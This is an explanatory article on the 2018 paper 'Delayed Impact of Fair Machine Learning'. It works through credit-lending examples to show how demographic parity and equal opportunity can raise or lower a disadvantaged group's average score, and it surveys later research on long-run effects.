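# Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning: the 2018 paper by Liu, Dean, Rolf, Simchowitz and Hardt

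## Credit scores, fairness rules and the question the paper asked

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) examines what happens to a disadvantaged group after an institution adopts a fairness rule for its automated decisions. Its running example is a bank that lends by credit score. Researchers had proposed several rules to stop such a bank from treating one group worse than another. In the paper's simple mathematical model of lending, a fairness rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the model's parameters. This result contradicted the common view that such rules make the group better off.

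The five authors, Lydia T. Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt, were at the University of California, Berkeley. An early version of the work was presented to a Berkeley class on fairness in machine learning in autumn 2017. A preprint followed in March 2018, and the paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm. ICML (2018) lists it as one of two winners of the Best Paper Award. The other, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was about defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. The conference accepted more than 600 papers, according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). A year later the same five authors published a five-page version of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) at the International Joint Conference on Artificial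 Intelligence, in a track for the best papers of sister conferences.

### Lending by score and cut-off

A credit score summarises a person's borrowing record in one number, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. In the simplest scheme, the lender picks a cut-off and lends only to people who score above it. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, gives the example of a loan that earns the bank $300 if the borrower repays and costs it $700 if the borrower defaults. Such a loan breaks even on average when the borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, since 0.7 × 300 and 0.3 × 700 are both 210. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore set its cut-off at the score where 70% of people repay. This profit-maximising rule has no fairness constraint.

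Actual cut-offs follow the same logic. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give 620 as a common American cut-off for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850. In their data, that score corresponds to an 18% default rate, where default means failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months.

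When two groups have different distributions of credit scores, a single cut-off will usually pass different shares of each, even if the lender doesn't know anyone's race. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff matched the credit records of 301,536 people, drawn in June 2003, with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. About 30% of Black people in the sample had scores in the lowest tenth, against about 8% of non-Hispanic white people. If a lender had set its cut-off at the middle of the overall distribution, roughly 55% of the white people and 15% of the Black people would have passed.

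Approval rates can also differ between groups that are equally likely to repay. In the simulated data of Wattenberg and colleagues, the blue and orange groups are equally likely to pay off a loan, but their scores are spread differently, so the most profitable common cut-off gives the orange group fewer loans.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

A group's selection rate is the share of its members that a lender approves. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. That share is called the true positive rate. Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity in a 2016 paper, and he also co-wrote the 2018 paper that tests it.

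A made-up example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose there are only three scores, and 90% of people with the top score repay, 60% with the middle score and 20% with the bottom score. In group A, 20% of people have the top score, 35% the middle and 45% the bottom. In group B, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. Overall, 48% of group A would repay (18 + 21 + 9) and 72% of group B (54 + 15 + 3). On the $300 and $700 terms above, only loans to people with the top score are profitable, so the bank approves 20% of group A and 60% of group B.

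To satisfy demographic parity without changing its lending to group B, the bank must approve 60 of every 100 people in group A, which means everyone with the top or middle score and five people with the bottom score. Equal opportunity requires only 50 approvals. The true positive rate in group B is 54 out of 72, or 75%, so the bank must approve 36 of the 48 people in group A who would repay. It reaches 36 by approving the 20 people with the top score, 18 of whom would repay, and 30 people with the middle score, of whom another 18 would repay.

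| Rule | Group A: selection rate | Group A: true positive rate | Group B: selection rate | Group B: true positive rate | Defaults per 100 people in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 20% | 37.5% | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 14 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 83% | 60% | 75% | 20 |

A bank under either rule seeks as much profit as the rule allows. If group A makes up a small part of its customers, the most profitable way to comply is to keep lending to group B unchanged. If group A is larger, the bank meets demographic parity partly by lending less to group B.

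Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the example, a bank that knew in advance who would repay would lend to 48% of group A and 72% of group B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity. Using the Federal Reserve's data and a break-even repayment rate of 82%, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 69.8% under demographic parity and 99.3% with a single cut-off for all races.

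Under either rule, the lender will usually have to set a different cut-off for each group. Liu and colleagues note that separate cut-offs may face legal challenges, but treat them as generally unavoidable for some of the criteria they study.

### What the rules were supposed to achieve

Both definitions concern who receives a loan today, not how the borrowers fare next year. Yet people usually want such a rule because they believe the group has had too little access to credit and will do better with more. Liu and colleagues observed that claims that fairness rules protect disadvantaged groups tended to rest on intuition and often lacked a rigorous argument.

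A person who repays a loan gains a better credit record and can borrow more easily afterwards. But a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank, because the borrower's score falls and the next loan becomes harder to get. Neither fairness rule accounts for this harm. Demographic parity counts a loan that ends in default as the same gain for the group as a repaid loan, and equal opportunity ignores defaulters. In the example above, moving from the profit-maximising rule to demographic parity brings group A 22 more repaid loans and 18 more defaults per 100 people, and a regulator cannot judge from either definition whether that is a good exchange.

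Data from one point in time cannot show how a fairness rule will affect borrowers later. A typical dataset contains each person's score, group and repayment outcome, which is enough to calculate selection rates and true positive rates. It doesn't record how a loan changed the borrower's later position, and it may lack repayment outcomes for some people, since a lender never learns whether those it turned away would have repaid. Each rule would also produce its own later population, which the old data do not sample. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) report in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that researchers still commonly weigh performance against fairness on a historical dataset, although every lending policy helps shape the population it is later applied to.

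Hardt and colleagues had already proved a related limit in 2016. They constructed two imaginary worlds, in one of which the most accurate score draws directly on group membership. In the other, it is a measure such as wealth, which determines repayment and differs between the groups. Only the first score looks like profiling, but the joint statistics of group, score and repayment are identical in both worlds, so no test that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore offered their rule as a way to find problems worth investigating, and warned against treating it as a proof of fairness. In 2018, Liu and colleagues added a question about the future, and to answer it they needed an explicit assumption about how a loan affects a borrower.

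### The one-step model

The model follows one round of lending and then stops. There are two groups, A and B, and A is the disadvantaged one. Every person has a score x, a whole number between 1 and some maximum. The other ingredients are these:

- π_A(x) is the share of group A that has score x.
- τ_A(x) is the probability that the bank approves a member of group A with score x. Under a plain cut-off it is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below.
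- ρ(x) is the probability that a person with score x repays.
- u(x) is the bank's expected profit on a loan at score x. If the bank gains u₊ from a repaid loan and u₋ (a negative number) from a default, then u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).
- Δ(x) is the expected change in the borrower's score. If repayment adds c₊ points and default adds c₋ (again negative), then Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The change in group A's average score is then

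Δμ_A = Σ π_A(x) · τ_A(x) · Δ(x), with the sum running over all scores x.

The change for group A is calculated by multiplying, at each score, the share of the group with that score by the chance of approval and the expected effect of a loan, then adding up the results. Replacing A with B gives the change for group B. The bank chooses the approval probabilities that maximise its total profit over both groups, weighted by group size, subject to any fairness rule in force.

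In the three-score example, if a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes off 150, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, then Δ(x) at the top score, where nine people in ten repay, is 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150, or 52.5 points. The profit-maximising bank lends only at that score, to 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Group A's average score therefore rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points and group B's by 31.5. Both groups gain, but the gap between them widens by 21 points, which is a fair reason to want the bank to lend more to group A. However, every extra loan in group A goes to someone with a lower score, where Δ(x) is smaller and may be negative.

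The model relies on several simplifications. The sum includes a term only for people who receive loans, so Liu and colleagues in effect assume that the scores of people the bank refuses stay the same on average. Outside events may raise or lower individual scores, as long as the mean does not change. This assumption is convenient but debatable, because a refusal can itself do damage.

The paper also assumes that ρ(x) is the same for both groups, so the score captures everything relevant about a person's chance of repaying. But in the data that the simulation later drew on, the Federal Reserve found that, at similar scores, Black borrowers had higher rates of serious delinquency on average than other racial and ethnic groups, and Asian borrowers did better than their scores predicted. The assumption also makes a single cut-off for everybody the profit-maximising rule. If ρ(x) differed between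 the groups, a bank free to use group membership would make more money with two cut-offs.

Liu and colleagues stop after a single round because, they argue, the designer of a lending system usually knows when it will next be evaluated and perhaps redesigned, and changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the lending decisions over longer periods. The model can still be run for further rounds. Many of the results also hold if Δμ_A stands for a measure of the group's well-being other than the credit score.

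### The main positions

Liu and colleagues conclude that no fairness rule is safe to impose without a model of how decisions change people's outcomes. Defenders of demographic parity see it as a long-run remedy, because a group that has had little credit needs access to it to catch up, even if the first round of lending goes badly. Other researchers think one step is too short to judge by. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, treats lending-style decisions as a sequence that can steer a population towards states in which the decision-maker gives up less to be fair. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) argue that policy should pursue welfare directly, by setting requirements for a decision's later impact instead of for approval rates.

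## Why the authors say a fairness rule can lower a group's average score

Liu and colleagues base their argument on a graph called the outcome curve. Its horizontal axis is a group's selection rate, and its vertical axis is the resulting change in the group's average score. A selection rate is enough to describe a lending policy because their lender selects borrowers from the highest score down. They prove that, if expected profit and expected score change both rise with the score, no other way of choosing the same number of borrowers gives the lender more profit or the group a larger average gain.

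The curve starts at zero, since a lender that approves nobody changes no scores. At selection rate β, its slope is Δ(Q(β)), the expected score change of the next person in line, whose score is Q(β). Early loans go to people who will almost certainly repay, so the curve climbs steeply. As the lender works down the list, the chance of repayment falls and the climb slows. The curve turns down once the next borrower's expected loss of points from default exceeds the expected gain from repayment. If the lender carries on, these losses can push the group's average below where it began. In a group with no good prospects for repayment, the curve may fall from the start.

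Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's average score "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where the group's average ends up lower than it would have under the profit-maximising rule, which can happen even when the average rises.

### A worked example

Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so the lender breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. Repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so the borrower's expected score change is zero when that chance is two in three. At the highest of four score levels, where the chance of repayment is 95%, the lender's expected profit is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 units, and the borrower's expected gain is 0.95 × 75 − 0.05 × 150 = 63.75 points.

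| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Expected score change | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.75 | +63.75 | 10% | 40% |
| 85% | +0.25 | +41.25 | 10% | 45% |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | −1.50 | −37.50 | 60% | 5% |

People with a 75% chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money on them. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable to the lender also raises the borrower's expected score (in their notation, u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0), and this is true for everyone in the table. With these linear formulas, the assumption holds if the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower. Here the ratios are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Their reason for the assumption is that a lender loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults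 but earns only interest when the borrower repays. Later researchers have questioned how well such assumptions fit actual lending.

Given the assumption, the profit-maximising rule can never cause active harm, because the lender approves only people on whom it expects a profit, and all of them have a positive expected score change. But a group may still gain less than it could have. In the example, the lender approves 20% of group A, whose average rises by 0.1 × 63.75 + 0.1 × 41.25 = 10.5 points. It approves 85% of group B, whose average rises by about 44.

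If the lender also approved the people in group A with a 75% chance of repaying, the group's average would rise by a further 3.75 points. The total gain would then be 14.25 points at a selection rate of 40%, which is the peak of A's outcome curve. Everyone left in the group has an even chance of repaying, so each extra percentage point of lending lowers the average by 0.375 points. At a selection rate of 50%, the gain has fallen to 10.5 points, the same as under the profit-maximising rule. Between 50% and 78%, the group suffers relative harm, although its average is still higher than before the lending. At 78% the gain is zero, and above that the group suffers active harm.

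A fairness rule therefore helps group A if it raises the group's selection rate from 20% to less than 50%, but neither rule's definition guarantees that the rate will stay below 50%.

### Why the size of the group matters

Under demographic parity the lender keeps raising the common selection rate as long as the next loans in the two groups make a profit between them. If g_A and g_B are the groups' shares of the population, the condition for going beyond a rate β is

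g_A · u(Q_A(β)) + g_B · u(Q_B(β)) > 0.

At a common rate just above 40%, the next borrower in group A has a 50% chance of repaying and loses the lender 1.5 units on average. The next borrower in group B has an 85% chance and earns the lender 0.25. If group A is 20% of the population, the sum is 0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.1, so the lender stops at 40%. If group A is 13%, the sum is −0.195 + 0.2175, which is slightly positive, so the lender continues to 85%, where it runs out of profitable borrowers in group B. The lender switches from 40% to 85% when group A falls below one seventh of the population, or 14.3%.

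Above that share, the lender complies partly by selecting fewer members of group B. With group A at 20%, demographic parity cuts B's selection rate from 85% to 40% and its average gain from 44 points to 25.5.

The calculation for equal opportunity is similar, except that the lender has to raise the two groups' true positive rates together. In group A, 63 of every 100 people would repay, so adding one percentage point to the true positive rate takes 0.63 more repaid loans per 100 members. Once the selection rate has reached 40%, the next applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender has to make 1.26 loans, which lose 1.89 units. The same increase in group B takes about one loan per 100 members, at an 85% chance of repayment, and earns 0.25 units. The gain in B outweighs the loss in A only if A is less than 11.8% of the population.

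| Group A's share of the population | Rule | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Profit-maximising | 20% | 85% | +10.5 |
| 20% | Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | +14.25 |
| 20% | Equal opportunity | 40% | 48% | +14.25 |
| 13% | Demographic parity | 85% | 85% | −2.6 |
| 13% | Equal opportunity | 40% | 48% | +14.25 |
| 10% | Demographic parity | 85% | 85% | −2.6 |
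| 10% | Equal opportunity | 85.4% | 85% | −2.8 |

At 20% both rules take group A to the peak of its curve, and at 10% both cause active harm. Between 11.8% and 14.3%, group A gains under one rule and loses under the other. These cases differ only in the relative size of the groups, not in anyone's chance of repaying.

### The general results

The theorems in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* extend this reasoning to other score distributions. Each fairness rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Stagnation occurs only when the selection rate falls exactly where the curve crosses zero. If the profit-maximising lender approves a sufficiently larger share of group B than of group A, then for some range of A's share of the population, each rule leaves A better off than profit maximisation would. In the example, demographic parity does so when A makes up between 14.3% and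 75% of the population. Above 75%, the lender leaves A's selection rate at 20% and cuts B's to match.

Demographic parity causes active harm when two conditions hold. The first is that group A's average score would fall if the lender approved its members at the rate most profitable for group B. The second is that group A makes up a small enough share of the population. The 2019 version of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* notes that both conditions could count as forms of disadvantage. So a group may be most exposed to this harm when it is small and far behind, which is when the case for a fairness rule can seem strongest. A similar result holds for equal opportunity.

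Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always better for the disadvantaged group, A. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity harms A while equal opportunity helps, and others in which the reverse is true. They also give one set of conditions under which equal opportunity is the safer choice. The two groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with B's shifted upwards, and the chance of repayment must rise linearly with the score. Lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average must also raise that average. Under these conditions, equal opportunity helps A whenever demographic parity does, and for some population shares it helps A when demographic parity would harm it.

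Equal opportunity can also go wrong in the other direction, by giving group A fewer loans than the profit-maximising rule would. Demographic parity never does this as long as the profit-maximising lender approves a smaller share of A than of B. An example from the paper's appendix shows how equal opportunity can. Scores run from 1 to 6, and for a person with score x we can take the chance of repayment to be x/6 and the lender's expected profit to be x − 4. In group A, 80% have a score of 5 and 20% have a score of 1. In group B, 90% have a score of 5 and 10% have a score of 3. B is the better-off group, and a profit-maximising lender approves everyone with a score of 5, which is 80% of A and 90% of B.

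Out of 100 people in group A, 70 would repay, and about 66.7 of those 70 have a score of 5, so the true positive rate is 95.2%. In group B, 80 would repay and 75 of those have a score of 5, so the rate is 93.75%. Group A's rate is higher because its low scorers are so unlikely to repay that they hardly affect it. To equalise the rates, the lender can make unprofitable loans to people in group B with a score of 3, or refuse some profitable borrowers in group A. If A is a minority, refusing those borrowers costs the lender less, and A's selection rate falls from 80% to 78.75%. The lost loans would have raised A's average score, so this is relative harm. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to high inequality within group A.

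If the model is changed so that refusal itself raises or lowers people's scores, the outcome curve moves up or down. Liu and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold if the benefit of approval over refusal increases with the score and the profit-maximising rule does not lower the group's average score.

### When the lender underestimates a group

So far the lender has known everyone's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender that systematically underestimates the scores of group A. They prove that, under the profit-maximising rule and under demographic parity, it will approve fewer members of the group than it would if it knew the true scores. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors also lead it to underestimate the group's true positive rate.

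The case for a fairness rule is stronger when the lender underestimates group A's chance of repaying. In the worked example, suppose the lender estimates a 75% chance for people whose actual chance is 85%. It then approves only 10% of the group, for an average gain of 6.4 points. A fairness rule produces a larger average gain at any selection rate from just above 10% up to 61%, compared with 20% to 50% when the scores are accurate.

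Underestimation can also make excessive lending less likely. If the lender wrongly estimates that the lowest scorers in group A have a 40% chance of repaying, it expects to lose 2 units on each of them instead of 1.5. Demographic parity then raises lending to 85% only when A is less than 11.1% of the population, down from 14.3%. A regulator therefore has more reason to impose one of these rules if it suspects that a score is biased against a group than if it trusts the score.

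### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the Federal Reserve's credit data from 2003. They describe the data as a sample of 301,536 TransRisk scores, which the credit-reporting agency TransUnion uses to predict serious late payment. But 301,536 is the number of people sampled, and about 20% of them had no score. Black people were among those less likely to have one. In *delayedimpact*, the code for the simulation, Liu directs users to a processed dataset that accompanies a textbook on fairness and machine learning. Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that draws on the same textbook, counts 174,047 people in its version of the data, which gives each racial or ethnic group's distribution of scores and repayment rate at each score but no individual records.

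The simulation compares Black people (18% of the modelled population) with non-Hispanic white people (82%). It uses the same score changes as the worked example. Unlike the theory, it lets the repayment rate at a given score differ between the groups, to match the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference could reflect errors in measuring one group's scores.

The authors tested two levels of lender caution. In the first, a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, as in the worked example. Demographic parity then caused active harm to Black borrowers by giving them too many loans. Equal opportunity didn't, and it changed their average score by about as much as the profit-maximising rule did. In the second, a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, and neither fairness rule caused active harm.

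The more cautious lender breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment, compared with 80% for the other. It therefore wants to lend to fewer white people, which lowers the lending rate that demographic parity has to match, and it loses more on each risky loan to a Black borrower. Its profit-maximising policy also turns away more people who would gain from a loan, so there are more people a fairness rule could help. Whether demographic parity harmed Black borrowers depended on the lender's costs, even though the scores and repayment rates stayed the same.

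The simulation is good evidence that the pattern in the theorems can arise with realistic score distributions, but much weaker evidence about what demographic parity would do to actual borrowers, because the authors themselves chose the score changes and the lender's profits. The repayment data are also an imperfect guide to how a new loan would turn out, because they count seriously late payments on existing accounts as well as new ones.

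### Aiming at the outcome directly

One response would be to apply the fairness rules less strictly. Liu and colleagues consider a lender that pays a penalty for the gap between the groups instead of having to close it. Its selection rates then lie between those of the profit-maximising rule and those of the strict rule. In the worked example in which group A is 13% of the population, suppose the penalty per member of the population is a multiple of the gap in selection rates. With a multiple of 0.1 units, the lender approves 40% of A and still approves 85% of B, which is a good result for both groups. With a multiple of 0.2, it approves 85% of A, and the group's average falls. A regulator would need to know the outcome curve to pick the right penalty.

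A regulator who knows the outcome curve doesn't need to equalise anything between groups, so Liu and colleagues propose an outcome-based rule. The lender maximises the change in group A's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The solution is again a cut-off score, which the lender lowers until it reaches the peak of A's curve or the profit limit, whichever comes first.

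In the worked example, the lender earns 0.1 units per member of group A under the profit-maximising rule and 0.05 at the peak, so a budget of 0.05 units per member is enough to raise A's selection rate from 20% to 40% and its average gain from 10.5 points to 14.25. With half that budget, the lender would approve 30% and the average gain would be about 12.4. With a larger budget, it would still stop at 40%, because further loans would lower the average gain.

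The outcome-based rule can cost the lender much less than a fairness rule. If group A is 20% of the population, demographic parity also brings group A's selection rate to 40%, but it cuts lending to group B by more than half. That costs the lender 0.10 units per member of the whole population, out of a maximum profit of 0.35. The outcome-based rule costs 0.01 and leaves group B's loans unchanged. But it does not equalize the two groups' selection rates, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks equal access to credit matters in itself.

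Liu and colleagues say that the outcome-based rule's value as a basis for regulation also depends on how accurately Δ(x) is estimated. Suppose a default takes 300 points off a borrower's score instead of the estimated 150. People with a 75% chance of repaying would then lose 18.75 points on average from a loan. A lender that still aimed for 40% would cut group A's average gain from 7.5 points to 3.75, and a rule meant to help the group would cause it relative harm.

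## Where later work disagrees about the effect of a loan and the long run

Most of the later disagreement stems from two choices Liu and colleagues made in the 2018 model. They set how much a loan helps or hurts a borrower, and they modelled only one round of lending. Researchers who choose differently often view demographic parity more favourably.

### What a loan does to the borrower

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes that repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150; these figures are not estimates from borrowers' records. Some later models use a milder penalty for default. In the main simulations of *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) assume that repayment tends to raise a score and that default leaves it unchanged. No loan can then lower a group's average score, so the outcome curve never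 turns down. In the four-level example from the previous section, demographic parity pushes group A's selection rate to 85% if the group is small enough. At that rate, A's average score rises by 41.6 points if defaults leave scores unchanged, but falls by 2.6 points with the 150-point penalty.

The gentler assumption is hard to defend for a credit score, because the score is meant to predict late payment. It is more plausible for other outcomes, such as wealth. The size of the penalty is still an open empirical question, and it can't be determined from a lender's ordinary records. People who get loans differ from people who don't, so comparing their later scores would mix the effect of the loan with the effects of whatever got them approved.

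A lender could measure the effect by approving a random selection of applicants it would normally refuse and comparing their scores a year or two later with those of similar applicants it turned down. Some of those approved would have to come from well below the current cut-off, because a fairness rule adds loans there. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, object that measuring lasting damage to a protected group requires applying rules that will probably cause it, which they consider ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. This objection is strong against a whole lending policy but weaker against a small trial among people who might well gain from a loan.

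### When the lender profits from harmful loans

Liu and colleagues' proof that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average credit score assumes that the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's. This may not hold for a lender that has good collateral or charges very high interest, since it may lose little when a borrower defaults.

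Suppose that in the four-level example a default costs the lender 0.9 units instead of 4, while a repaid loan still earns 1. Someone with an even chance of repaying now brings an expected profit of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 units. The lender therefore approves everybody, and the average score in group A changes by

0.1 × 63.75 + 0.1 × 41.25 + 0.2 × 18.75 − 0.6 × 37.5 = −8.25 points.

Group B's average still rises by 44 points. Both groups have selection and true positive rates of 100%, so the lender satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. A regulator who checked only those two rules would find nothing wrong. Applying the outcome-based rule would reveal the problem, and satisfying it here would require less lending. Refusing the 60% of group A who have an even chance of repaying would cost the lender 0.03 units per member of the group and change the group's average loss of 8.25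 points into a gain of 14.25.

If a default costs the lender between 1 and 3 units, however, the profit-maximising rule is neither too cautious nor too generous, because it leads the lender to stop at the peak of A's curve. Lenders' accounts, which record what a default costs after fees and recovered collateral, would show which case applies on their side. Measuring the borrower's side again requires the kind of trial described above.

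### The cost of being refused

In the 2018 model, the scores of refused applicants stay the same on average. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that a declined credit inquiry may lower a score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. They also point out that, in the model, a group whose good borrowers are refused more often will still fall further behind.

Another footnote gives a way to add the cost directly. Let Δ_p(x) be the expected change in score for an approved person and Δ_n(x) the expected change for a refused one. Then

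Δμ_A = Σ π_A(x) · [τ_A(x) · Δ_p(x) + (1 − τ_A(x)) · Δ_n(x)].

The value of a loan is now the difference between Δ_p(x) and Δ_n(x). In the four-level example, people with an even chance of repaying lose 37.5 points on average if they get a loan. If they would lose more than that when refused, they are better off with the loan, and no amount of lending to group A is too much.

In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. In the four-level example, that figure reverses the ranking of the rules. The profit-maximising rule lowers A's average by 29.5 points, because it refuses 80% of the group, while demographic parity at a selection rate of 85% lowers it by 10.1 points. This does not contradict the 2018 theorems, because Liu and colleagues claim that their results carry over only if the profit-maximising rule does not lower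 the group's average. In the example, that condition holds only if a refusal lowers a score by no more than about 13 points.

The 50 points are an assumption, like the 75 and the 150. The direct penalty for a declined application may well be small, but a person who cannot borrow may also fall behind on other bills. One could estimate the combined effect by comparing applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups are nearly alike except for the decision. But the estimate would hold only near that cut-off, and a fairness rule may move the cut-off a long way.

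### Separate cut-offs and the law

Most of these calculations let the lender set a different cut-off for each group. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race and sex, among other grounds, so a lender that openly used a different cut-off for each race would risk a legal challenge. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the law may restrict the group-specific cut-offs they study.

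A single cut-off avoids this difficulty. If a score means the same thing in both groups, as the 2018 theory assumes, then the score below which a loan stops helping borrowers is also the same. Lowering the common cut-off to that score puts each group at the peak of its outcome curve. In the original four-level example, where a default costs the lender 4 units, the lender would approve 40% of A and 95% of B. With A at 20% of the population, this would reduce the lender's profit by 0.03 units per person, from a maximum of 0.35. That is three times the reduction under the outcome-based rule, but the lender would not need to know anyone's group.

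### Meeting the same borrowers again

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the single round of lending but judge a policy by how it performs when the lender applies it again to the population that the first round changed. Their lender minimises (1 − λ) times its own loss plus λ times a measure of unfairness, where λ is between 0 and 1. On the original population, raising λ never reduces the lender's loss. They ask whether this is also true on the changed population.

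In the original four-level example, a borrower at the lender's break-even point has an 80% chance of repaying, so the loan earns nothing on average today. If the borrower repays, and the chance of repaying next time rises to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.25 units. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore adds an expected 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units in the next round, while refusing the applicant adds nothing. A lender that looks ahead would lend to applicants slightly below its break-even point.

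Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If lending to disadvantaged borrowers at the break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would, then for any sufficiently small fairness weight, some higher weight does at least as well for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them. Fairness here means limiting the worse-off group's losses, such as its refusal rate.

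They tested the result on the 2003 credit data with 500,000 simulated applicants, assuming that a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. With score changes of +75 for repayment, −150 for default and −50 for refusal, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice in this sense. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The critical weight was 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points, and 0.27 when it added 150.

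This is weaker support for demographic parity than it may seem. When the lender had to narrow the gap in refusal rates, as demographic parity requires, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, to as much as 700. Under that requirement, its loss in the next round was lowest when fairness had no weight. The comparison also leaves out any losses on the extra loans in the first round.

A gain for the lender also does not imply a gain for borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a test in which scores could only fall, and only after a default. The lender's accuracy improved as it gave more weight to fairness, even though Black applicants became less likely to repay. Their defaults had lowered their scores, so the lender could correctly refuse more of them.

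### Demographic parity as a long-run remedy

The strongest case for demographic parity concerns its effects over many rounds. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2018) proved that imposing demographic parity in a temporary labour market can lead to an equitable long-run equilibrium in a permanent one. Liu and colleagues compare this work to economic arguments for affirmative action and call their own framework complementary. Their framework covers any decision for which someone can supply Δ(x), while a model built for one domain can support specific conclusions about the long run.

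Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, make a similar case with a simpler model. A fixed number of people will succeed if selected, namely those with the highest scores, and a perfectly accurate institution selects exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equal opportunity. After each round, a group's average score changes as follows:

new average = (1 − α) · old average + β · selection rate.

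Here α is the share of their score that people lose each round, for example through living expenses, and β measures the benefit of being selected. The authors' illustration has 100 people in the protected group, 200 others and 50 places, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. If the protected group starts with an average score of 1.0 and the others with 1.1, the institution selects about 14.8% of the protected group and 17.6% of the others, and the averages become 1.24 and 1.43. The others' lead grows from 10% to 15% and keeps growing until the protected group receives nothing and the others' average settles at 2.5.

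Under demographic parity, the institution selects one person in six from each group, and both averages settle at 1.67. The groups are then identical, so equal selection rates no longer conflict with accuracy. The average over the whole population is 1.67 with or without the rule, so in this model demographic parity divides the long-run benefits of selection equally without reducing the total.

The weak point of Paaßen and colleagues' model is that failures do the protected group no damage. Until the two groups' averages meet, demographic parity makes the institution select some members of the protected group who will not succeed. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, each of those failures would lower the borrower's credit score by 150 points. Paaßen and colleagues say that their model is not necessarily realistic, and offer it as proof that in some contexts even a perfect classifier leads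 to lasting inequality.

### Equal opportunity over many rounds

Other researchers have simulated the 2018 lending problem over time. Srinivasan (2020) describes ML-fairness-gym, a Google simulation tool, and the results that D'Amour and colleagues obtained with it. They compared a profit-maximising lender with one that satisfied equal opportunity at every step. In the simulation, repayment raised a borrower's score, default lowered it, and the same people could apply again.

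The equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent too much to it. The gap in average credit became wider than under the profit-maximising lender. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans, and Srinivasan notes that the group could be considered better off by number of loans or worse off by credit scores. More simulation cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about what to value. If borrowers spent the money on something useful, a lower score might be worth accepting.

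The simulation also showed that equal true positive rates at every step can still produce unequal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 40% of the people who would repay in each group in the first year, and 80% in the second. If group 1 has 100 such people in the first year and 300 in the second, its rate over both years is 280 out of 400, or 70%. If group 2 has 300 and then 100, its rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. The lender satisfies equal opportunity each year, but over both years a creditworthy person in group 2 is much less likely to get a loan.

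These findings are evidence against equal opportunity as a long-run remedy. They do not test Paaßen and colleagues' claim, because neither lender followed demographic parity.

### People who change after a refusal, or stop applying

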